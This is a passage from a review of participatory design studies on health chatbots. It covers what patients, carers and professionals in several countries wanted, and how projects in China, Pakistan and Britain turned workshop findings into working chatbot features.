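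Four other studies are now mostly of historical interest because they collected their data before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so their participants were judging or imagining much weaker software. *Conversational Physical Activity Coaches for Spanish and English Speaking Women* (Figueroa, Luo and colleagues, 2021) tested a chatbot that encourages exercise. *Designing Chatbots with Black Americans with Chronic Conditions* (Kim, Muhic and colleagues, 2022) asked people at high risk from COVID-19 to design a chatbot for the pandemic. *Leveraging Chatbots to Combat Health Misinformation for Older Adults* (Peng, Lee and Lim, 2024) studied false health claims, and *Chatbot-assisted self-assessment (CASA)* (Nadarzynski, Knights and colleagues, 2025) studied sexual health. Complaints that a chatbot can't follow a conversation are out of date, but opinions about companies, relatives and doctors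 have probably lasted better.

| Study | Participants | Date | Design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peters and colleagues | 97 lay people and professionals in Peru, Argentina and Wales | May and June 2024 | Seven one-day workshops |
| Poulsen and colleagues | 32 young people | Published April 2026 | Online workshops, including tests of Mia |
| Jeon and colleagues | 13 young adults of colour, aged 18 to 24, on the US West Coast | Summer 2026 | One two-day workshop, including conversations with ChatGPT |
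| Figueroa and colleagues | 18 low-income women in the US, 10 of them Spanish speakers | August 2020 to April 2021 | Interviews, tests of a prototype and one workshop in Spanish |
| Kim and colleagues | 18 Black Americans with chronic conditions | November 2020 to March 2021 | Individual online interviews with a design task |
| Peng and colleagues | 17 Americans aged 50 and over, 15 of them white | December 2021 | Five online workshops |
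| Nadarzynski and colleagues | 1,287 people in the UK, 41 of whom gave interviews | 2022 | Online survey, then interviews |

### Before seeking care

In Huancayo, where six lay people took part, participants wanted a chatbot to tell them where to get suitable care and which tests to have. They imagined it helping someone until a professional could take over, by explaining first aid, keeping the person calm and showing interest. One participant said it could run on WhatsApp in both the countryside and cities, because WhatsApp needs little bandwidth.

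Peters and colleagues go further and propose the chatbot as an "on-ramp" to formal care. It could ease people's worries about the clinic, explain what the clinic offers and prepare them for a visit. This is largely the researchers' own inference from stories about people who avoid clinics, but it is sensible. A message listing the required documents could have helped José, the character who didn't know he had to queue and bring them. A chatbot can do much less for people who stay away because the clinic is too far or staff once treated them badly.

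The young people in the Mia workshops described this stage in the most detail. They wanted to check their own symptoms to see if they needed help, and to browse services without committing to any. Some wanted the services sorted by place and cost without having to share their own location. They thought a first conversation with software might be easier for someone who fears stigma or feels powerless in front of a clinician. However, the discussions included only people already seeking or receiving care, so they can't show whether Mia would reach anyone who avoids services altogether.

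Most of the 18 Black Americans with chronic conditions also wanted a chatbot to connect people with health services. Many had read a lot about COVID-19 because they were at high risk, and they worried about friends and relatives who hadn't. One woman, a bus driver, designed a chatbot that would pass people's questions to health officials and non-profit groups and bring back the answers. Others wanted a chatbot to tell them whether they qualified for a vaccine and where to get one.

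Latin American participants complained about false health news, but the idea of using a chatbot to counter it came mainly from Peters and colleagues. The older Americans asked for this directly, and all five of their workshops discussed a fact-checker. One group invented Joe, a truck driver who listens to the radio for hours, and gave him a talking bobblehead called Helpful to check what he hears. Another participant wanted the chatbot to tell her when the evidence changed on something she had looked up.

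Still, Peng and colleagues found that the worst problems arose between people who knew each other. When someone corrects a friend, the friend may feel attacked and hold the belief more firmly. Participants in two workshops therefore wanted a neutral chatbot to join private conversations between people who disagreed, such as Dick in California and Jane in Florida, two characters who argued about COVID-19. Participants in three workshops wanted a chatbot that would teach people to judge claims for themselves.

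The researchers had chosen 15 of these 17 people because they did well at spotting false claims in an earlier test. The participants talked a good deal about how stubborn other older people were, and those people might have designed something different.

One woman in the study by Kim and colleagues doubted that facts alone would persuade people in her community. She had heard many Black Americans say that the COVID-19 vaccine was rushed, and thought they would believe otherwise only if they heard it from "a brother". The chatbot she proposed would represent Black leaders and ask people why they were hesitating. She was the only participant to propose this role explicitly, although others hinted at it. A clinic that wants to counter a rumour may therefore need to choose the messenger as carefully as the wording.

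### While waiting, and getting ready for a visit

The professional in Córdoba saw a use for a chatbot during the long wait for a consultation. One of the Black American participants, who had used the companion chatbot Replika during the pandemic, also imagined a chatbot filling in when a therapist was unavailable. In her example, a therapist who would be away the next day told the patient to talk to the chatbot instead. The chatbot would also make appointments and update the therapist on how the patient was doing.

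The young people in the Mia workshops wanted emergency contacts, ways to calm down in a crisis, and a record of the episode to go over with a clinician later. They expected Mia to direct anyone in danger to professional help. A woman waiting two months for a routine appointment may welcome information from a chatbot, but someone in crisis at midnight needs a person, and a chatbot is most useful then if it helps them find one quickly.

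The evidence on preparing for a visit comes almost entirely from these 32 young people. They wanted reminders about appointments and therapy homework, material to read before a session, and help with the forms at a first visit. They also wanted Mia to remember their history. Young people who move between services often have to repeat the same painful story to people they don't know, which can bring the distress back. A summary could spare them some of the retelling if the next clinician reads it.

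### After the visit

Some Latin American participants thought a chatbot could check whether patients had understood what they were told at an appointment, and add to it. This fits their stories about patients who were too anxious to listen. Professionals in Peru and Argentina also valued explanations that used more than words. One in Huancayo suggested gestures, images or drawings, and another in Córdoba mentioned videos and stories. A chatbot on WhatsApp could send a drawing of how to use an inhaler, which might be more helpful than a simpler paragraph for a patient who has difficulty reading.

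The young people in the Mia workshops wanted similar help with treatments. They wanted Mia to compare the options, explain what each involved and describe the research behind it. Most preferred a short answer first, with more detail if they asked for it.

They also saw a danger in this, because a patient might lose trust in both Mia and the clinician if the two gave different advice. Suppose a doctor tells a man to rest his knee for two weeks, and that evening the clinic's chatbot suggests exercises. Both may be reasonable for a sore knee, but only the doctor has examined his. A chatbot that works from the doctor's notes would be less likely to contradict her, but it would need access to the clinic's records, and the notes would have to be clear enough for it to explain.

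### Living with a condition

Professionals in Córdoba designed a chatbot for people with coeliac disease, who have to avoid gluten for life. It would suggest recipes and places to eat, show the prices of suitable foods, pass on news of donated food and help people stay motivated. The prices and donations matter because people can't follow a diet they can't afford. Another professional there warned that the advice would have to vary by country because diets differ so much.

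The Córdoba workshop mixed health professionals with AI specialists. Peters and colleagues noticed that the health professionals sometimes asked for features like clients, while the specialists explained what was feasible and suggested alternatives. This probably made the ideas more practical. But the proposal came from professionals, and people with coeliac disease might have asked for something different.

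The 18 women who tested the exercise chatbot also wanted it to offer healthy recipes and health information. Those in the Spanish workshop also asked for payment reminders, activities for children and help for young people who want to go to university. Spanish speakers in particular wanted their relatives to use the chatbot too, which fits the accounts of families making health decisions together. One English speaker said her three daughters always needed something from her. A chatbot that found an activity for the girls might improve her fitness more than one that sent her another reminder to walk.

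People in several studies wanted advice that fitted their circumstances. A student in the Black American study knew that many people where she grew up could not spend $50 on three healthy meals, so she wanted her chatbot to suggest cheaper ones. Another woman wanted it to ask what mattered most to her at the moment. These ideas date from 2020 and 2021, but the young adults of colour who tested ChatGPT in 2026 similarly complained that its advice did not fit their circumstances.

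One participant, an Asian international student, told ChatGPT about burnout and her wish to repay her parents' sacrifices by succeeding. It recommended self-care, which she felt treated a problem rooted in family and culture as an individual one. She had given her age, gender and country of origin, but ChatGPT still described her as an immigrant building a new life. Two Hispanic participants asked about a white friend who supported anti-immigration policies. ChatGPT said it was okay to stay quiet, which seemed wrong to them because they thought people sometimes have to stand up for their community.

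Participants wanted the chatbot to ask about their background at the start, and one suggested a page like the form a patient fills in at a first clinic visit. This supports the proposal that a chatbot should ask more and assume less. The participants were talking about culture, which the Google experiment on follow-up questions did not study. But the 13 participants didn't test a chatbot that asked such questions. Jeon and colleagues also noticed that participants rarely discussed what might happen to the personal details they wanted to give.

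### Honest with a machine, wary of its owner

The professional in Córdoba who said that patients tell the truth to computers was speaking about other people, but Nadarzynski and colleagues surveyed potential patients themselves, about sexual health. They tried to reach ethnic and sexual minorities. The sample was ethnically diverse, with over a quarter Asian and another quarter Black. Most respondents were in their twenties, and 86% were heterosexual, so the survey is weak evidence about sexual minorities.

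Most people said they would be somewhat comfortable giving information to a chatbot. They were least comfortable sharing details that could identify them, which averaged 2.6 on a five-point scale where higher scores meant more discomfort, compared with 2.3 for sensitive health information and 1.7 for demographic details. Comfort levels didn't differ significantly between ethnic groups.

In interviews, one person said that stigma around sexually transmitted infections in Colombia was so strong that someone living there would prefer to speak to a machine. Another would have found it easier to tell a chatbot than a male doctor about a sexual problem. But one interviewee didn't feel comfortable "just telling a computer", and another worried about having all that information linked to an email address.

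This proves less than it may seem to, because people were predicting what they would tell a chatbot, and nobody compared their predictions with what they actually told one. In the survey, people who were uncomfortable discussing sexual health with professionals also tended to be less comfortable telling a chatbot. That weakens the hope that chatbots could reach the people who hide most from doctors. Some of them may well prefer a machine, but others may not want to tell anyone.

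Participants in other studies had more specific fears about their data. One older American imagined an insurer finding her medical information ten years later and marking her as a troublemaker. A Spanish-speaking woman said that sharing her location would make her feel watched. In the Black American study, one man was willing to tell his chatbot about his health but not his finances, even though he wanted advice he could afford to follow.

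Fear of being overheard also conflicts with some of the services people asked for. The older Americans wanted a fact-checker that could respond to the television as they watched, but it would have to listen all the time. Participants in four of their five workshops discussed privacy, including the fear that a chatbot would listen without consent. A button that turns on the microphone would be a reasonable compromise, although a viewer would then have to suspect a claim before the chatbot could check it.

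The young people in the Mia workshops worked out a compromise in which the full conversation would stay private unless they chose to share it, but clinicians could see Mia's summaries, recommendations and warnings of risk. This would let someone ramble or swear without a clinician reading it, but a summary could still reveal a secret. If it says that a patient has started to harm herself, the clinician learns something she may have been hiding. Patients would need to know this before they start typing, and some would then type less.

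A chatbot may not be able to keep patients anonymous and also keep their doctors informed. A man who tells an anonymous chatbot that he has stopped taking his tablets can get good advice, but his doctor will go on prescribing them. The chatbot can suggest how to raise the subject or offer to pass on a message, but he has to decide whether to tell his doctor.

### What the Latin American participants refused

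Some participants in the Latin American workshops were adamant that a chatbot should not diagnose or prescribe, pretend to be human, share or exploit patients' data, or create unrealistic expectations of what it can do. Participants also feared that chatbots would replace contact with staff and that companies would use a show of empathy to sell things. Peters and colleagues list these two fears as risks and the other items as limits, and don't report how many people held each view.

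Building such limits into a chatbot may not be enough, because participants had been able to get the test chatbot to go beyond its medical limits by talking to it. They also worried about false or outdated information, and about people medicating themselves or becoming dependent on the chatbot.

Participants in Córdoba talked at length about their fear of selling, and objected to the idea that a company could use the trust created by a kind reply to make a sale. Suppose a chatbot comforts a woman who has found a lump, then mentions that a private clinic can scan her tomorrow for a fee. Even if the information is true, she may be grateful for the kindness and find it hard to tell whether she needs the scan.

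The older Americans saw the same problem as a question of ownership. One wondered whether there was a way to "take the profit motive out of the AI", and participants doubted that the US government would regulate technology companies properly. One group designed an app with the logo of the Mayo Clinic, a well-known non-profit hospital group, which they considered less political than a government agency. They weren't very interested in how the software worked. One man said he couldn't judge an algorithm, so an explanation would only leave him trusting whoever gave it. He and others preferred to have someone they trusted examine it.

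Young people in the Mia workshops, by contrast, wanted to see the chatbot's reasoning and the research behind each recommendation. This may be a generational difference, but the young people had also tested a product that showed its reasoning, while the older group had mostly seen pictures and promotional videos.

Even within the Latin American workshops, people disagreed about data. Professionals suggested that chatbots could collect data for public health, which might help a health ministry notice a dengue outbreak early. But a patient who has told a chatbot about her fever may see this as the kind of sharing that other participants wanted to forbid. A designer would have to go back and ask whether people object to any use of their data, or mainly to its use for profit.

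### Where does a diagnosis begin?

The most common medical limit was that a chatbot should not diagnose or prescribe, which a professional in Córdoba said is "what the doctor is for". But one lay person in Huancayo wanted a chatbot to say which tests to have to confirm an illness. Choosing a test requires suspecting an illness first, so a chatbot that recommends a blood sugar test to a woman who is always thirsty has taken a step towards diagnosing diabetes, even if it doesn't name the disease.

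In the British interviews on sexual health, one person made a similar distinction, expecting a chatbot to estimate the risk of chlamydia but not to say whether a symptom was chlamydia. Even a risk estimate could have a large effect on what people do. If a chatbot told them they were at higher risk of an infection, 51% of those surveyed said they would visit a clinic, 17% would call one and 14% would order a home test. If it told them their risk was lower than average, 42% would do nothing. People often don't do what they predict, but a wrong estimate of low risk could keep someone from getting a test they need.

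The young people in the Mia workshops wanted the chatbot to have an even larger role. They wanted one of Mia's main tasks to be assessment, which meant interpreting their symptoms and drafting a first treatment plan and safety plan. Two things may explain why this differs from the Latin American refusal. Mia was originally meant to help professionals with assessment, so participants were discussing a tool that already did this work. They also expected clinicians at the service to see its recommendations, a protection missing for a patient in Huancayo who follows a chatbot's advice alone, two hours from a clinic.

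A blanket rule against diagnosis may therefore be too simple. It might make more sense to ask which conclusions a chatbot may reach before a clinician has checked them. People can also change their minds when they use a product. In one trial of a working chatbot, users most valued getting a first diagnosis.

### Kindness from software

Participants across the Latin American workshops expected a chatbot to be empathic but didn't say in detail what this would involve. The women who tested the exercise chatbot gave examples. Spanish speakers liked the idea of encouragement when friends and relatives were busy, and one imagined a depressed person receiving a message and thinking, "wow, somebody remembered me". The software would have sent that message on a schedule, without anyone remembering the recipient, who might know this and feel better anyway, or feel worse on realising it.

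The wish for a kind chatbot is hard to separate from the rule that it should never pretend to be human. Most of the Spanish-speaking women found the chatbot human-like. In one part of the test, a researcher secretly wrote the replies, and participants couldn't tell the researcher from the software. The researchers told them afterwards. Current models write far more naturally than that prototype did, so patients may not know what they are talking to unless the clinic tells them clearly.

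Many of the Black American participants wanted the chatbot to look like a doctor because they thought people would trust it more. One woman wanted the picture to assure users that they were talking to a certified professional. If no professional is there, such a picture is the kind of pretence the Latin American participants ruled out. A man in the same study named his chatbot Mom because his mother had always looked after the family's health. That name seems more honest than a picture of a doctor, since he was unlikely to believe he was talking to his mother.

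Others thought a friendly manner would make a chatbot less believable. A university student in that study wanted plain facts in a robotic style, because friendliness reminded her of the people who spread false information about COVID-19. The older Americans wanted their mediator to be unemotional for a similar reason.

The two studies from 2026 are more alike, as participants in both saw limits to the emotional support a chatbot could give. The young people in the Mia workshops wanted a warm, supportive tone, but they thought Mia should act as a guide and that acting as a friend would be inappropriate. They doubted that it could understand experiences as complex as their own. In the American workshop, the student with burnout found ChatGPT excellent at comforting her but thought the relief was temporary. A Black participant had deliberately avoided using chatbots for his mental health because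 he expected to get the same advice as everyone else. When he tried ChatGPT in the workshop, it encouraged him without asking what was causing his anxiety, and he took this as a lack of real empathy.

Much of the disagreement arises because people have different situations in mind. Someone asking whether a vaccine is safe may prefer a dry answer, but someone who has just lost her mother will not. The woman who had used Replika said a chatbot should not respond to a death as it would to a bad maths test. She wanted it to be available whenever she needed to talk, but insisted that eventually "you have to talk to a human being". Few people in any of the studies wanted software to be someone's main source of comfort.

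### More care, or an excuse for less?

The strongest argument for a health chatbot is that it can be available when no person is. Latin American participants wanted it for people who live far from a clinic or have little money, and young people in the Mia workshops hoped it would shorten waits and relieve overstretched services.

The same young people feared that services would use a chatbot to justify offering less human care. A professional in Huancayo similarly worried that technicians might stop talking to patients and their families because the chatbot had made it unnecessary. An aide in the American study of home care asked whether the technology would take her job, but these participants worried mostly about losing human contact with staff.

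Both the hope that a chatbot will free up staff time and the fear that it will replace staff are reasonable. If a chatbot handles a third of a clinic's calls, the receptionist has more time for the callers who need her most, but the clinic can also decide that it needs fewer receptionists. Improving the chatbot can't settle the matter, because the clinic decides how to use the time saved. The clinic could promise in advance to use that time for longer appointments, and publish its staff hours so that patients can check.

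A chatbot also may not widen access for everyone. Some of the Black American participants said that people in their communities lacked a reliable internet connection, and one thought that those who most needed the chatbot were the least likely to have reliable internet. The study only accepted people with a computer, a webcam and internet access at home. Several of the Spanish-speaking women needed help from researchers or relatives to start a conversation with the exercise chatbot, and one used her phone's voice input because she had difficulty reading and typing. People who can't use a chatbot may get through to the clinic by phone faster if others stop calling, but they will be worse off if the clinic cuts its phone staff.

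### A pregnancy text line in Kenya

*Can an AI chatbot save lives by answering texts about pregnancy?* (Bouscaren, 2026), a report for the US broadcaster NPR, describes a chatbot already operating in Kenya that answers questions about pregnancy and new babies. It is meant to reduce the number of women who die in pregnancy and childbirth. The service is a vital source of information for people who can't easily search online, and its use of text messages avoids some of the problems with internet access that worried the Black American participants.

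The objection that a chatbot would replace staff is weaker where patients have few staff to ask. A patient at the neighbourhood clinic loses contact with a person when a chatbot replaces the receptionist. But a pregnant woman who can't easily look up an answer may also have no nurse to text, so without the chatbot she might get no answer until her next appointment. Refusing the chatbot could do her more harm than good, even if the same refusal protects patients in a well-staffed city.

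Bouscaren mentions two questions that come up in pregnancy: whether avocados are safe to eat and whether swelling is normal. Almost everyone in the workshops would be happy for a chatbot to answer the avocado question. The answer is the same for nearly all women and fits in a short text.

The answer to the question about swelling depends on the woman. Swollen feet are common late in pregnancy and usually harmless, but sudden swelling of the face or hands can be a sign of pre-eclampsia, a complication involving high blood pressure that can kill both mother and baby. A chatbot that replies that swelling is normal is in effect making a diagnosis, and a mistake could be fatal.

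Under the limits the Latin American participants proposed, the chatbot would answer the question about avocados and a midwife or nurse would answer the one about swelling. The chatbot could still help by asking where the swelling is, when it began and whether the woman has a headache or blurred vision, then telling her how urgently she needs to be seen. But someone has to measure her blood pressure and test her urine to find out whether she has pre-eclampsia.

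## How do workshop findings become a working chatbot?

In a design workshop in China, an older woman said that she didn't know how to start talking to a health chatbot. Someone had to turn her remark into a requirement that developers could work from (people need guidance on how to begin), then into a feature (a short video), and then into a test (do people who have seen the video have better consultations?). Different people often take these steps, sometimes months apart, and the workshop participants may not be there to correct them. Three recent projects recorded enough of the steps to show where participants' meaning was kept or lost.

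### Starting with chatbots that already exist

The woman was helping to design P&P Care, a primary-care chatbot for parts of China with few doctors. In *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) describe how 12 patients, 8 carers and 16 health workers, all from Beijing, worked on it with eight researchers.

The work began in September 2024 with trials of three popular Chinese health chatbots. According to the team's own account, *Building a primary care chatbot with people, not for them*, the researchers asked how such a tool could be useful and were politely told that it wasn't. People struggled with medical terms and long answers, and didn't know how to correct a chatbot's mistake, steer the conversation or keep it to a reasonable length.

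The opening question assumed that a chatbot could help, but people still felt able to say that the three existing ones didn't. They were rejecting those three products, though, and the team went on to build a fourth. In the Latin American workshops, Peters and colleagues asked for stories of any conversation about health, and heard about bus fares, in-laws and criminals posing as health workers. Complaints about existing chatbots are much easier to turn into features than these stories, because the complaints are already about what a chatbot does.

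Eight of the 12 patients cared more about living with an illness over the years than about treating individual symptoms. The finished chatbot provides only part of what they wanted, by suggesting screenings and lifestyle changes.

### Trading places

Li and colleagues organised the work in four phases. In each, community members and researchers did their own jobs and also acted out each other's.

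| Phase | Community members | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding the context | Described problems with existing chatbots; played researchers and defined success | Set out technical and ethical limits; played patients using the chatbots |
| Creating together | Led workshops on prototypes; played designers | Wrote technical specifications; played users with low literacy |
| Testing and refining | Commented on prototypes; helped choose the scoring criteria | Revised the prototypes and tested them on simulated patients |
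| Putting it into use | Ran pilots and identified local obstacles | Looked for groups the chatbot served badly; tested it under poor conditions |

The exchange was meant to prevent tokenism, in which researchers invite people to a workshop and then ignore them. Engineers had to describe symptoms as an elderly patient with little medical knowledge might. Community members judged each prototype by asking, "Would I actually use this?"

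The clearest result came when community members took the role of researchers and were asked what they would value most in a health chatbot. They came up with two of the scoring criteria. One was conciseness. The other, which a panel of doctors might never have thought to include, was "attention", the team's term for whether a consultation lasted about as long as the patient expected.

The researchers' side of the exchange is less convincing because an engineer can't easily forget what kind of message a language model handles well, even while pretending not to know a medical term. Li and colleagues also had no comparison group that worked without role play, so we can't tell how much it added.

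### From not knowing how to begin to a 30-second video

The older woman was most afraid of starting the conversation badly. "I don't want to say the wrong thing," she said. Another participant worried about giving incorrect information and ruining the consultation.

The team both changed the chatbot and prepared the patient. P&P Care asks about symptoms, medical history, living conditions, habits and mood, so patients don't have to know what is relevant. It then suggests one to three possible diagnoses, with the evidence for and against each, and one to three tests. Some participants in Latin America would not have let a chatbot do this.

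For problems the chatbot couldn't solve, the team made video lessons on starting a consultation, ending it, managing the time and choosing what to cover. Patients preferred short videos, so none was longer than 30 seconds. Of the 36 community members, 34 wanted to pick lessons in any order, and the team allowed that.

The woman was afraid of making a mistake. A lesson teaches her to avoid mistakes, which leaves the responsibility with her. A chatbot that recovered easily from a bad start would relieve her of some of it. Li and colleagues call the problem a lack of "AI health literacy", which makes it sound like a shortcoming of patients. Her remark could also have led a team to spend more on the chatbot and less on lessons.

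To improve and test the chatbot and the lessons, the researchers created 1,200 simulated patients who hesitated and described their symptoms vaguely, as people in the workshops had. They used 600 to improve the chatbot's instructions, 300 to improve the lessons and the last 300 to check the results. Five experts and two lay people scored the conversations. Simulated patients given the lessons showed better awareness of their health needs.

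However, the researchers had built the lessons into the rules that these simulated patients followed, whereas a real patient can skip a video or forget it. In the Oxford experiment, everyday users did much worse than the chatbots alone, and its report, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, concludes that simulated patients do not predict the failures that occur with real people. Li and colleagues later tested the lessons in a randomised trial with more than 2,000 people, which is far better evidence.

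### Voice, and a bad connection

Li and colleagues then ran two pilots. In the first, 12 of 20 patients in Beijing preferred to speak, a preference the team associated with older people and those who have difficulty reading. The team added speech-to-text so that patients could dictate their messages to the chatbot.

Speech-to-text lets someone who can't type ask a question, but it doesn't help someone who can't read the answer. It can also introduce errors. If a man says he can't feel his foot and the software writes that he can, the language model may give sensible advice for the wrong problem. P&P Care's audio system covers more than 200 Chinese dialects, but it handles some regional varieties poorly.

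In *Voice-first generative artificial intelligence in healthcare requires end-to-end patient-safety validation*, Hussein (2026) proposes testing the whole path from what a patient says to what the patient then does. In an imagined example, a Somali-language chatbot for people recovering from surgery misses one warning sign, which is enough to stop its release, however good its average score. Nobody has tested the proposal yet, but the principle seems right, because transcribing greetings correctly doesn't help a patient whose report of a numb foot is missed.

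The second pilot involved 50 patients in the study's other ten provinces. In the mountainous areas of Sichuan and Chongqing, only 4 of 10 consultations were completed because the internet connection was too slow and unstable. Although this sample was small, the failure was common enough to be worth fixing.

The engineers made four changes:

- On a slow connection, the chatbot took in less of the earlier conversation and gave shorter answers.
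- The phone stored some material so that parts of the service worked offline.
- The software waited longer before giving up, and separated the stages of its work so that a delay in one did not block the rest.
- Text took priority over other data.

They tested these changes on a simulated network that was worse than most real ones. It lost 60% of data packets and had a 20% chance of dropping the connection every ten seconds, so a connection had only about a one in four chance of lasting a minute. Even so, 98% of the simulated consultations reached the end. In the later trial, few people in the countryside or in cities dropped out because of the network.

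With the first change, a woman in the mountains now gets an answer, but it may be shorter and take less account of what she said at the start. That is surely better than no answer. Still, a test that counts only finished consultations can't show whether her consultation was as good as one in Beijing.

The problem was also discovered late, four months after the first workshops. The original 36 participants all came from Beijing, so probably none had tried to use a chatbot in the mountains. If the neighbourhood clinic has patients in a valley with a poor signal, it could invite a few of them to the first workshop, or take a phone to the valley and try it.

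### Menstrual health on WhatsApp

*Designing Around Stigma* (Shahnawaz, Shafique and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers in Lahore, Pakistan, designed a chatbot for a subject that many families avoid. Two women researchers held six workshops with 30 students aged 18 to 22 at a public women's college. The five women in each workshop were classmates, so they already knew each other.

The facilitators started briefly with health. They broke the ice by admitting they had once believed a myth about periods, or by telling a funny story, and the students often debated whether such beliefs were true. The students then tried ChatGPT on a researcher's phone. Only two had used it before, though 28 knew My AI, the chatbot in the messaging app Snapchat.

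Watching people use a general chatbot exposed problems that would have been hard to predict. ChatGPT suggested lying under a tree to relieve period pain, but these women had no private outdoor space. One student asked about the belief that "filthy" blood stays inside the body. ChatGPT once answered that no impurity remains, but another time it advised seeing a doctor if filthy blood remained, which made the myth sound like a medical condition.

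The researchers then built a chatbot and tried it for a week with seven of the students, who found it slow and couldn't tell whether it had received their messages. The team made it faster and turned on WhatsApp's read receipts. Next, 13 women from three colleges used it for two weeks and sent 403 messages.

| Workshop finding | Design decision | What happened in use |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap data packages covered WhatsApp but not web browsing | Run the chatbot on WhatsApp | One woman said it saved her time and data; two worried about their numbers leaking |
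| Students skimmed ChatGPT's long answers | A persona prompt asking for friendly answers of up to 120 words | Women liked the direct answers and could ask for shorter or longer ones |
| Students wrote Urdu in Latin letters, often mixed with English | A program that classifies each message as Urdu or English | Five women wrote in Urdu, five mixed the languages and three used English |
| ChatGPT contradicted itself about "filthy" blood | Answers based on a gynaecologist's replies to 47 questions and myths | Two researchers and a doctor monitored the conversations and saw no harmful answers |
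| Most students avoided voice input | A chatbot that works by text | One woman said she would hesitate to speak her problems aloud |
| Some students shared a phone with relatives | No special privacy feature | Of six women who shared a phone, three hid or deleted the chat |

The finding about voice is the opposite of the one in Beijing. A patient who reads with difficulty may need to speak, while a student whose mother is in the next room may need to type to avoid being overheard, so neither team should have copied the other's feature. A clinic that serves both kinds of patient should offer voice and typing.

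The last row shows a requirement that never became a feature. The workshops showed that the chatbot should protect people who share a phone, but the team built it on WhatsApp and relied on the app's existing tools for archiving and deleting chats. Women who shared a phone with a sister or mother had to use those tools themselves, though some didn't mind if she saw the messages. WhatsApp was still probably the right choice, because many students couldn't afford the mobile data that a more private app would have needed.

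### Arguing with the family's advice

Women used the chatbot to check what their families had told them. One asked whether sanitary pads or cloth were better. When the chatbot said pads were safe, she objected that most people say they cause infections. It replied that poor hygiene was the cause, whether she used pads or cloth. Another woman had always heard that she shouldn't take medicine for period pain. After the chatbot told her it was safe, she took a medicine she already knew, to see what would happen.

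Several students checked the chatbot's answers on Google, and one consulted her sister before passing on advice to a friend. This is encouraging, but the study covered 13 students over two weeks, and they may have used the chatbot mainly because it was new. Shahnawaz and colleagues relied on interviews and messages, so they can't say how much anyone learned.

Urdu verbs can show the speaker's gender, and the chatbot used the feminine form for "I will do" without being told to. A woman who had been uneasy about asking personal questions relaxed when she concluded that the chatbot was female. Shahnawaz and colleagues now recommend presenting such a chatbot as a female helper, though they admit that this may hide that it isn't human. Participants in Latin America insisted that a chatbot should never pretend to be a person. Using feminine verbs and stating plainly that the chatbot is software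 might satisfy both groups, though the statement could undo some of the comfort the verbs provide.

### When "warm" doesn't mean warm

The most revealing mistake was about *taseer*, the belief that foods and medicines have a hot or cold nature that affects the body. Eggs and meat count as hot, and many people think they make bleeding heavier. Yogurt and cucumber count as cold.

One woman asked whether medicine from her dentist could be making her period heavier. The chatbot said some drugs affect clotting. When she then asked whether the medicine was "warm", the chatbot told her medicines are not warm and repeated the point about side effects. The answer was medically correct, but the chatbot had taken "warm" literally and missed her question.

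The students had already debated hot and cold foods in the workshops, and the list of 47 questions included one about having cold water or other cold things during a period. But one question and its answer can't explain a whole way of thinking about the body. A gynaecologist can say that cold water is harmless without mentioning *taseer*, and a search program looking for a passage about dental medicine would be unlikely to retrieve an answer about water. An extra page explaining *taseer*, with a few examples and some respectful wording, might have prevented the mistake. The team could add this page in an afternoon once someone noticed it was missing.

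Women also asked the chatbot about subjects that hardly came up in the workshops: pregnancy, the menopause, vaginal discharge, urinary infections and polycystic ovary syndrome, a common hormonal disorder. Shahnawaz and colleagues think the students were too uncomfortable to discuss these in a group. This explanation is plausible, although different women used the chatbot, so the comparison isn't clean. If a team treats the workshop list as complete, its chatbot will be least prepared for the questions people find hardest to ask each other. The team can find missing subjects by reading the first weeks of messages, as long as the users have agreed to it, but one woman said she would change what she asked depending on the gender of the person reading.

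### Technically correct advice about ADHD

*An Evidence-Based AI Virtual Assistant for Young People* (Bryant, Hallett and colleagues, 2026) includes a table that lists each workshop and the changes that followed. The researchers were designing a British chatbot for people aged 16 to 25 with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), working with young people who have ADHD, parents and health professionals.

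Some changes are easy to follow. A young person designed the logo. After a workshop on language, the team decided that the chatbot should use plain words, explain technical terms and avoid "deficit" and "disorder" outside clinical definitions. Two other entries begin with "None made", but each then lists things the chatbot should do, such as breaking complex information into smaller pieces. The table therefore mixes finished changes with ones the team hopes to make later. Still, few teams publish one this candid. The neighbourhood clinic could keep a similar table with two more columns, one for the participant's exact words and one for how the clinic will check the result.

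In nearly every workshop, participants asked to be able to customise the chatbot. When the team asked them to choose between alternative designs, they often wondered why they couldn't have both. The workshops left the choice of character open, but the prototype ran on a commercial platform with a limited set of animated characters, and the team picked a woman in blue medical scrubs. Some of the six people who tested the prototype thought she looked professional. One found her "not friendly at all" and suggested an animal instead, and another wanted to be able to switch her off.

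The choice of sources caused a more serious loss. Participants wanted trustworthy, evidence-based information and less familiar information about how to get care. The developer gave the chatbot documents from the National Health Service (NHS) and from NICE, the body that writes England's clinical guidelines. These documents were trustworthy but worked against the request for information about getting care, because guidelines describe what services should offer, and local services often offer less.

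The testers liked the chatbot's general advice about ADHD but found some of its answers about services "technically correct" but unrealistic. Four of the six wanted it to volunteer information about Right to Choose, a rule that lets patients in England pick another provider, which may have a shorter wait. One parent could look up official advice without help and wanted to know "how to hack the system". Bryant and colleagues point out that a young person new to the system wouldn't know what was missing from the answers.

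Parents who have spent years getting a diagnosis for a child could write some of the missing pages. Their advice would differ by region, and someone would have to check it and keep it up to date. But without it, the chatbot will keep describing a service that many of its users can't get.

The researchers summarised the workshops in a specification document, but admit that they sometimes struggled to explain what users wanted because they and the developer used different professional language. In China, engineers took part in the role play and could ask a patient what she meant. An easier safeguard is to have a participant read the specification before building starts. Bryant and colleagues do not claim that their prototype works. They never tested its Arabic, Bengali, Polish and Romanian versions because nobody answered their request for young speakers of those languages.

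### When a good local answer gets a bad mark

A team can build everything participants said into its chatbot and still judge the result with a test written for a different place. Developers often use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with rules for scoring the answers. OpenAI's HealthBench, one of the best known in health, has 5,000 conversations. Doctors wrote a list of criteria for each conversation and gave each criterion a value between −10 and +10. A grading program checks each answer and adds the full value of every criterion the answer meets.

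In *Beyond the Rubric*, Dey and colleagues (2025) put 330 HealthBench questions on sexual and reproductive health to Myna Bolo, a WhatsApp chatbot for women in a poor community in Mumbai. The chatbot answered 244 and got consistently low scores, although local health workers had rated several of the answers highly.

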